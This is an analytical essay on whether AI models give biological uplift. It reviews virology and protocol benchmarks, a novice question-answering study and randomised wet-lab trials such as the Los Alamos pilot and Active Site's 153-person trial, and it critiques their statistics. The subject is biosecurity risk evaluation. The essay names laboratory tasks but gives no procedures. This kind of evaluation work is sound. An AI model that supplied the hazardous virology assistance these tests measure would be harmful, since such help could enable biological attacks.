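The comparison between o3 and expert virologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the researchers collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists, who drew on problems from their own laboratory work and had nearly six years of research experience on average. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The researchers then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test omits general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that the researchers considered too hazardous.

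Virologists also took the test, each answering questions in the specialities they had named, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test, puts o3 in the 95th percentile.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, placing it in the 81st percentile.

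Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that Google released in February 2024, also beat the median virologist. Its release came within weeks of the RAND and OpenAI planning studies, so at least one model was already good at written troubleshooting when the planning results looked most reassuring, although the virology test did not exist until a year later. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the virology questions without images rose more than fourfold over that period.

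By 2026, developers routinely reported scores on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes them, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model, Beam, among the best on the questions without images. The Beam report describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and says experts averaged 21.1% on the other 107. Scores on those 107 aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8% on the original 322 questions. Newer scores also add little to the comparison with people, because o3 had already beaten nearly all the virologists.

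### Why virologists scored so low

A score of 22% understates the virologists' ability because the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must pick out every true statement and no false ones.

As an invented example, take a question with six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six right with a probability of

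0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225,

which is close to the virologists' average. Someone who is right about 87% of the statements will get 0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43, which is close to o3's score. If the real questions behave roughly like this, o3 scored twice as high as the virologists by making mistakes on 13% of the statements instead of 22%. That is still a real advantage, but it's a smaller one than the headline scores suggest.

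The virologists also couldn't consult their colleagues, which people in a laboratory do all the time. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any other resource except AI. SecureBio suggests that working alone explains much of o3's lead, because the official answers record what several virologists agreed on, and a model that has learned from the whole field is good at finding that consensus.

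The same example shows roughly how much a majority vote could improve scores. Suppose three virologists each judge about 78% of the statements correctly and vote on each statement. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 88% of the time, and the group will answer about 45% of the questions correctly, slightly more than o3 did. Real colleagues share some misconceptions, so it would probably take more than three to reach that score. A model that can stand in for a few colleagues would matter most to the kind of person the warnings describe, who has none.

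SecureBio also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the official answer. Someone would have to run the experiments to find out which answer was right.

### Tests built from protocols

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol. It is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tasks, and its original version is multiple choice. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA and that experts averaged 79%.

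OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options and asked for short written answers, which another model marks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert at the 80th percentile of those tested scored 54%. That is 25 points below the average expert's score with the options. The two groups of experts were different and OpenAI had modified the questions, so removing the options may not account for the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to suggest that recognising the right diagnosis in a list is much easier than thinking of it.

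Another problem is that published protocols may be in a model's training data, or the model may be able to look them up. OpenAI therefore blocks the models it tests from certain websites, and it built a test called TroubleshootingBench from protocols that weren't online. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves or had adapted substantially from published ones. For each procedure, they wrote three questions by introducing a mistake and describing the result. They focused on physical steps, for which written instructions often leave out the important details. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols and had 12 other experts answer one question about each.

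In 2024, OpenAI introduced another test, a set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI calculated the test's expert score of 80% by taking the experts' most common answer to each question and marking those answers as if one person had given them, so it isn't a typical expert's score.

| Test | Form of answer | What the expert mark represents |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Pick every true statement | Average of individual virologists: 22.1% |
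| ProtocolQA, original | Pick one option | Average of individual experts: 79% |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | Write a short answer | An expert at the 80th percentile: 54% |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions | Pick one option | Experts' most common answers: 80% |

"Better than experts" therefore means something different on each test. A model could beat the average virologist on one test and lose to a group of biologists on another without being any worse at the second subject. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was good at answering written biology questions but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

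Some developers also use the term "tacit knowledge" very loosely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a section called "Formal and Tacit Knowledge", but in the test it uses there, the answer to each question is usually in one particular scientific paper. Such knowledge may be hard to find, but it is written down.

### What novices gained from the models

None of these scores measures uplift, because nobody worked with the model. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices questions of this kind in a study that used eight sets of tasks. Ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered most of the written questions over two months. Each alternated between using the internet alone and using it with a choice of AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people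 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program did the longer computer-based tasks, usually one each.

Zhang and colleagues report as their main result that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But that figure is an odds ratio, like the UK AI Security Institute's 4.7. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. Even the bottom of the interval would be a large gain, far larger than anything the planning studies found in January 2024.

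Novices did better with AI than without it on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. On a similar test about work with human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts did better on the fourth, a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

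The novices' lead over the virologists is much less certain than their gain over the internet. Experts scored 22.2% on the virology test, 5.5 percentage points below the novices. The novices answered only 60 of its questions, with two people assigned to each. Even if both had used AI every time, the standard error of the novices' average would be about 4 points, before allowing for uncertainty about the experts. The novices also had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had at most 30, so the extra time may explain some of the lead.

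Zhang and colleagues describe the study as giving people up to 13 hours, but only one task allowed that long, and it was the one on which AI didn't help. People with AI scored 53.4% on this task and people without it scored 58.2%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Everyone had received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and the researchers think this removed most of the need to search for information. (They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.)

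If that explanation is right, AI helped people on the other tasks partly by finding and explaining published information, the kind of help people warned about in 2023. The participants' own opinions fit this. When asked what the AI had been most useful for, 35% chose explaining concepts, 25% finding information, and only 12% detecting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues used AI to classify the participants' notes, they estimated that access to AI raised by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error. That estimate is somewhat suspect, because the classifier also recorded AI refusals for 22% of the people working without AI.

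### What gets lost between the model and its user

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Experts scored 32.5% on the molecular biology test, which was higher than novices with AI but lower than the model alone, so a novice who had copied that model's answers would have outscored them.

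Novices also appear to have scored lower on the virology test than a model they could consult. SecureBio had measured o3 at 43.8% on the full test, while novices with access to o3 and several other models scored 27.7%. The comparison is approximate because the novices answered only a sample of the questions.

An invented calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a model answers 44% of the questions correctly and a novice alone answers 5%. If the novice accepts the model's answer on 60% of the questions and follows their own judgement on the rest, they will score

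0.6 × 44% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 28%.

About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check its answers, which is usually good practice. But someone who knows little about a subject will often reject a correct answer or fail to notice a wrong one. About half of the participants weren't sure which model to believe when they compared answers. One got contradictory advice from Claude and Gemini and had to search elsewhere to decide between them. The participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%.

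The choice of comparison makes the loss look somewhat larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues often compare the novices with whichever model did best, but the novices couldn't have known which model that would be. On the human pathogens test, for which the researchers give the average for all the models, that average was 41.1% and the novices scored 41.3%, so there was no loss by that comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%, but that result is less reliable because a few participants found questions from the exam online.

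Scale AI concludes from the study that risk depends on how well people can use a model as well as on the model's capability. The gap may not last, because people may learn when to trust a model, and developers may make models better at explaining themselves to beginners. On a written test, the easiest way to improve would be to defer to the model more often, but in a laboratory, following a wrong answer can waste days of work.

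### The case that the tests capture know-how

AI Frontiers calls the virology test a reasonable proxy for useful ability because its questions come from problems that working virologists had faced. The results of Zhang and colleagues support part of this. Novices with the internet and up to 90 minutes per question answered about one in twenty correctly, while virologists with less time answered more than one in five. The gap shows that the test measures something that experience provides and that the novices evidently couldn't get from a search engine. This is the evidence that 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution requires, at least for written answers.

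SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a language model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive in the laboratory, and nearly all expected large gains. Their answers were guesses, because none of them was using language models for work at the time.

Competence at the bench doesn't require a high score, because practising virologists get most of the questions wrong and still run successful experiments. Novices with AI scored higher than virologists, but that wouldn't be enough for a laboratory to hire them. AI Frontiers draws a different lesson from the experts' low scores. If people who already have enough skill to cause serious harm do badly on the test, a developer that waits for its model to reach a very high score may be waiting too long. Both points are sound, so a person's score, whether high or low, is weak evidence of what they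 could do.

AI Frontiers also argues that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they offer hundreds of millions of people skills that a few hundred top virologists once had. This would follow only if each user acquired the model's full ability and could apply it to physical work. The first assumption conflicts with the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues overstate their own findings when they write that people with limited experience can now troubleshoot protocols, a task that once required years of training. Their participants answered questions about protocols, and the researchers call the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question.

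### The diagnosis inside the question

Critics of these tests can object more fundamentally that the expert who writes a question has already done much of the troubleshooting by choosing which details to include. For example, a baking expert might write that a dough made with fresh yeast stood in a hot kitchen for six hours and that the loaf collapsed in the oven, then ask what went wrong. The expert mentions the six hours and the heat because they matter. A beginner with the same loaf might report that the bread is flat and that they followed the recipe, and perhaps add the brand of flour. The beginner may not have noticed how long the dough stood.

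In the baking question, someone has already selected the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and decided that there is a problem to solve. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of this before a chatbot can help. They may also carry on to the next step without realising that an experiment has gone wrong. This objection applies especially to TroubleshootingBench because its questions describe the results of mistakes that were introduced deliberately. A real failure may come from several mistakes at once, or from a faulty machine that nobody has mentioned.

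Multiple-choice tests give test-takers even more help. One of Zhang's participants, working without AI, wrote that they had "mostly focused on the answers, rather than the scenario itself" to eliminate options. Another had the AI draft a procedure, then checked which options appeared in it. These are sensible ways to take a test, but someone troubleshooting a failed experiment doesn't have a list of statements that is certain to include some true ones.

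SecureBio anticipated part of this objection and accepted that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise. It argued that tutorials, manuals and AI models can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which people are then most likely to fail without experienced help. A model's score could also understate how useful it would be in a long conversation, because the test gives it no chance to ask the beginner questions, such as how long the dough stood and how hot the kitchen was.

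That reply is plausible, but the study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't test it. The novices could talk to the models until the time limit, but they began with a problem that an expert had already described. The study therefore shows what AI adds once somebody has stated the problem well, but not how often a novice could state it that well.

Newer tests use problems that arose in real work. According to *K-Bench* (2026), the software company Benchling built a test from changes that scientists had made to published protocols, and K-Bench itself uses requests that people had sent to a scientific AI agent. Such problems often have no single correct answer, which makes them harder to mark. Benchling's questions also still start after a scientist has recognized that something needs changing.

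A more direct test would have a novice and an expert watch the same harmless experiment fail and each describe in writing what happened. Researchers would then give both descriptions to the same model and compare its advice. If the advice were equally good, the objection would be much weaker. If the model solved the problem only from the expert's description, its score on expert-written questions would greatly overstate how much it could help a beginner working alone.

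## What happened when novices worked at the bench

Few researchers have measured uplift by having novices do laboratory work, because such studies are slow and expensive. The main public evidence comes from a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In both, about as many people finished the work with AI as without it. The pilot was far too small to show whether AI helped, but the larger trial is evidence against the large effects many experts had expected.

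### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues published the pilot in December 2025, 17 months after OpenAI announced its work with the laboratory. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1. Everyone received the same materials and the same goal of completing a common three-day procedure that involved nothing hazardous. Each person could try it twice, and a chemical test at the end showed whether they had made the right product.

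The researchers first tried a multimodal version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1, which worked in text, seemed to solve these problems, although people complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake like the red button instruction can waste hours at the bench and tempt a novice to improvise unsafely.

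On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the o1 group completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four. The chemical test confirmed the product for two of the three in the internet-only group and three of the four in the o1 group, so one person in each group had apparently completed every step without making the product.

If o1 had not helped at all, its users would still have led by three successes to one, or by more, on the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance. They would have finished with a lead of four to three or wider half the time. With groups of five, the o1 group would have needed four more successes than the other group for a statistically significant result.

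The totals are also hard to interpret because experts helped anyone who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another question to the chatbot. This let the researchers watch more people attempt the later stages, but nobody knows how many would have finished alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the procedure was probably too easy to reveal uplift, since most of the internet-only group completed it. They warned, however, that their own help might explain the high completion rate.

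The researchers call their study a pilot because they wanted to find out whether and how uplift could be measured in a working laboratory. They concluded that it could, but that significance tests suit such studies badly because participants differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather have observers record where participants go wrong and how they use the AI. Such records are useful, but the differences between participants are also a good reason to recruit more people, because random assignment makes larger groups more alike.

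### The design of the larger trial

Active Site ran its trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported the results in February 2026. It was the largest randomised trial of uplift in a wet lab. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* described it as the first, but the Los Alamos pilot, which also assigned people at random, had come out two months earlier.

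Only novices with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could take part. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total) and received an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study.

The 76 people in the internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the AI group could use the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. They started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use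 chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group.

Participants attempted five tasks. Three were "core" tasks that stood in for the practical work of producing a virus: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and measuring RNA. The laboratory was fully equipped, but staff taught only safety. Participants were given a goal for each task and had to work out the method themselves. They chose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked.

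Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues pre-registered their main question and how they would answer it. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Nearly all the staff were kept from knowing who had AI. Participants submitted their work under secret codes, and two couriers who took no part in the grading mixed the samples from both groups. The participants knew which group they were in.

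The researchers changed some of their rules. After the trial, for example, they lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach it reliably. They also replaced the planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. They made these changes before they knew which group had done better, which guards against choosing rules to rescue a disappointing result.

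### Four people with AI, five without

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The reported p-value was 0.759. If AI made no difference, so that the same nine people would have finished in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time. This calculation assumes that AI made no difference, so 76% is not the probability that AI made no difference.

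There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. If the true internet-only rate is 6.6%, the upper end would mean that AI roughly doubled the success rate.

Success also seems to have depended heavily on the individual. In the internet-only group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the group, or one person, would have managed all three, but five people did. A few capable people evidently accounted for many of the successes, and in a trial of this size the results depend a good deal on which group such people are randomly assigned to.

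### How large a gain the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. After pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The success rate they assumed without AI was nearly right for cell culture (53%), but several times the actual rate for assembling DNA (58.5%) and producing the virus (42%).

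The researchers later recalculated the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, using the internet-only group's actual success rate. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. AI would have had to raise the rate to roughly 19%, nearly three times the internet-only rate, for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detection.

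How dangerous a smaller gain would be depends on how much it raises the chance of an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled 10 more in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a complex pathogen, and if a study found that it also helped significantly with the other parts of an attack. The estimate is very uncertain. The trial had about a three in ten chance of missing a gain of 10 points, but the AI group did slightly worse than the other group, so the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. The trial is only roughly comparable to GovAI's scenario, because it supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

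The trial shows more clearly how many novices could do this work with the AI of mid-2025 than whether the AI helped them. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for people like these is unlikely to be much above 13%. Even if AI did help, the great majority could not finish in eight weeks.

### Results for the separate tasks

The plan also included separate comparisons for every task except the warm-up. More people succeeded with AI at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

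| Task | Internet alone | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |

Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant benefit from AI. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3%). The gap is 13.6 points, with an interval from 1.8 points worse to 28.1 points better. The p-value just misses the usual 5% cut-off, so this is stronger evidence that AI helped than the word "insignificant" suggests.

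However, it was also the best of four planned results, and the researchers did not correct for testing four tasks, reasoning that each involved a different skill. The kind of correction OpenAI used in its GPT-4 study would make the cut-off here 1.25%.

Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, normally at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, at 79.7% to 62.5% (p = 0.025). This comparison was also planned, but such comparisons are usually less reliable because people may drop out when the work goes badly. The losses were almost equal, 13 people with AI and 12 without, so there is little sign that they distorted the result. Hong and colleagues write that AI "did improve" cell culture performance, which is probably true but more confident than their planned test allows.

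Part of their reason is speed. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, reports that people with AI succeeded at cell culture six days faster. That figure compares the average time people spent without a success during the study, about 33 days with AI and 39 without. Both averages include people who never succeeded, so some of the six-day difference comes from more people succeeding with AI rather than from people working faster. The AI users who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four.

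Individual ability seems to have mattered about as much as AI. Novices who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, while those who had AI had about 1.8 times the odds. Walsh had drawn a similar lesson from RAND's planning study.

People who used the AI more did not clearly do better. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.71 to 2.73. That is too wide to confirm or contradict the UK AI Security Institute's claim that heavier users succeed more often.

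### The estimates made afterwards

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that used more of the data by combining all five tasks. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. It also assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks were related, so a result on one task shifted the estimates for the rest. They chose this model from four versions because it best predicted data they had held back.

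In the model, people with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If 20% of novices succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 28% would succeed with AI. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely. The model's probability that AI helped at least a little was 85.5%.

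For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, even though the AI group had done worse (the raw ratio was 0.79). There were so few completions that the estimate depended heavily on the other results, most of which favoured AI. That is reasonable if AI helps with different kinds of laboratory work to a similar degree. But if AI explains cell culture well and DNA assembly badly, as the raw figures suggest, an average over the tasks is a poor guide to a project that requires both.

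By Olvera's arithmetic, small gains on each task should compound. The raw ratios for the three core tasks are 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, which multiply to about 1.6. On that basis, about eight people with AI should have finished, but four did. Chance could easily explain the difference, as could a few able people accounting for many of the completions in both groups.

The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the control group got that far. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 out of 17.) The steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead can show up again at later steps. When the researchers allowed for this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability,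 depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

Each task also had a halfway mark, set before the trial began, and the results at these marks were less striking. Of the four tasks that followed the warm-up, the AI group was ahead on three and level on virus production, but none of the differences was significant. The halfway marks were also imperfect. The one for virus production measured something different from the final standard, and in the AI group only 10 people met it, while 14 met the final standard.

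The estimates made afterwards are the best available guess at the size of the effect, and they suggest a modest benefit. They are weaker evidence that there was any benefit at all, because the researchers chose these analyses from many possible ones after the main measure had proved uninformative. The researchers published their code, so others can check how much the results depend on that choice.

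Even the modest estimate is far below the gain that Zhang and colleagues found for written answers. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes from the two studies that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The results fit that conclusion, but the studies tested different people on different tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans suggest in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong advice from the chatbots also limited the novices' gain in the lab.

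### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how many people would complete the core tasks. All three groups overestimated the number, the virologists by the most.

| Median forecast | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

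The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that superforecasters understand laboratories better than virologists do. Of the 15 most accurate people, 10 were superforecasters, 5 were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to raise that rate by only a third, a smaller relative gain than the doubling the superforecasters expected and close to the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. If novices were already capable, there would be reason to worry about biological weapons with or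 without chatbots, so the low success rate among novices who had only the internet is reassuring in itself. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main contributions because experts had long disagreed about it.

The forecasts for the AI group were too high, and the trial's low statistical power does not explain the gap. If 27% of such novices could finish with AI, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and chance would almost never reduce that to four. The result also counts against the forecast of a large gain, because the trial had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 27% and did not detect one.

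After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They said their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### No repeat with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a bench trial of novices using 2026 models. Two related works came out in November 2026, but neither is a new trial. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the chat records from 2025, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret experimental data, with no people at the bench. The best evidence on what novices can do with AI in a laboratory is therefore more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

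The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Money wasn't the main cause of the delay. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million, less than its estimate of the cost of LAB-Bench, one of the written tests. METR would like such trials to run about every six months, as a check on the written tests that companies can run for each new model. Active Site suggests extending the method to people with more training, such as doctoral students.

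A repeat would need to be larger or easier to finish, because another null result could again leave open whether AI had doubled a novice's chances. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6% and the rate with AI rose to the 11% that forecasters expect for 2030, researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest giving people more time, so that more of them finish, and running larger pilots to set the difficulty.

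## Why the chatbots did not help more: wrong advice or missing skill

There are three main explanations for why AI made so little difference to the 153 novices. They may have had good instructions but lacked the skill to carry them out. The chatbots may have given them bad instructions. Or the chatbots could have given good ones, but the novices didn't know what to ask. A newer model that gives better advice should help straight away if the advice was wrong, but it may change little if the novices lacked manual skill.

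The low success rate without AI needs a separate explanation, because that group wasn't supposed to use chatbots. (Four of its 76 members admitted to occasional use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.) In its summary of the trial, Active Site attributes the low success rates in both groups to hard tasks, a short timeframe and inexperience. This doesn't explain why AI didn't do more to overcome these difficulties.

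### How the novices used AI

Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used chatbots more than any single website. But Hong and colleagues report that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any one chatbot. They suggest that a novice may learn some things better from a demonstration than from text, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. This supports the idea that the novices lacked practical skill. The comparison may slightly understate how helpful the chatbots were, though, because participants could divide their praise among several chatbots, while YouTube is one website.

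Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to believe it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the disappointment to the chatbots' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. That explanation leaves open whether the chatbots gave wrong advice or correct advice that novices couldn't use.

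The results for cell culture and DNA assembly are more informative. For cell culture, participants got step-by-step instructions from the chatbots, and the AI group did better than the internet-only group. For DNA assembly, the chatbots often recommended the wrong things, and the AI group did slightly worse. AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but it should have helped least there if manual skill were the whole problem. Neither difference was statistically significant, and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit the idea that the quality of the advice mattered.

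The cell culture result is also evidence against a strong version of the missing-skill explanation. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded without a teacher or a chatbot. As Hong and colleagues point out, this challenges the assumption that novices would find the task hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial's records of the DNA task support his account. Novices with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

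### Recounting the failures

In its account of the trial, METR asked how researchers could search hundreds of pages of chat records for wrong advice from the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an attempt to do this. They compared the chat records with participants' laboratory notebooks, starting with an early part of the DNA task.

Before starting the physical work on this task, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied list and a method that suited those materials. They could do all of this on a computer, so a lack of manual skill could not explain any failure by the chatbots at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues picked it because everything later depended on it and because the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check. They also expected a chatbot to get it right if a user gave it enough context.

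Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people succeeded. By that count, 44 people failed despite having the right materials, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several items, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted again, based on what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

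| People with AI | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 (by request) | 33 (by use) |
| Also used the right method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who seemed to have chosen correctly | 21% | 41% |

Another 17 people never requested any materials, so neither count measures their manual skill. Some may have left, since 13 members of the AI group did not meet the trial's attendance requirement.

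Of the 60 people who requested materials, 12 succeeded, or 20%. Of the 29 who used the right materials and method, the same 12 succeeded, or 41%. If everybody had chosen correctly and been equally able in the laboratory, the number of successes would have been

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25.

That is 13 more than the actual number. It would have given the AI group a 32% success rate on this task, compared with 18% for the internet-only group, and the gap would probably have been just wide enough to be statistically significant in the trial's planned test. On this reading, wrong choices could have hidden a substantial benefit from AI.

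Seventeen of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed. If all 60 had made the same choices but with flawless technique, 29 would have succeeded, 17 more than actually did. Perfect choices would have added 13 successes, so it makes little sense to attribute the failures to wrong choices or poor technique alone.

Better choices at this step probably wouldn't have changed the trial's main result either. Four of the 12 people with AI who assembled the DNA also completed the other two core tasks. If 25 had assembled it and the same proportion had completed the others, about eight people would have finished, or 11% of the AI group. That is more than the 6.6% who finished with the internet alone, but the difference would not have been statistically significant in a trial this small. And 11% is still far below the 27% that forecasters had expected. Bad advice could explain the rest of that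 shortfall only if the chatbots had also given it about the other tasks.

### What the recount leaves open

The estimate of 25 successes assumes that people who chose badly were as skilled at the physical work as people who chose well. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose badly would have failed even if they had chosen well, and say only that the success rate for the physical work "could be as high as" 41%.

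An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 30 of the 60 participants are careful and 30 are careless. Twenty-one of the careful people choose correctly, and they have a 50% chance of succeeding at the physical work. Eight of the careless people choose correctly, and they have a 20% chance. That gives 29 correct choices and about 12 successes, as in the trial. If everyone had chosen correctly, with the same chances of success, there would have been 21 successes, 15 among the careful people and six among the careless. Something like this probably happened in the trial, because a few able people seem to have accounted for many of its successes.

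Judging participants by their last attempt can also misidentify why they failed, because they could try as often as they liked. Someone might choose the right materials, fail because of poor technique, blame the materials and switch to the wrong ones. In the recount, that lack of skill would appear as a wrong choice. Someone else might be held back for weeks by bad advice, find the right materials in the final week and have no time for a second try. That failure would be attributed in the recount to laboratory work. The complete sequence of attempts in each notebook would show how common each case was.

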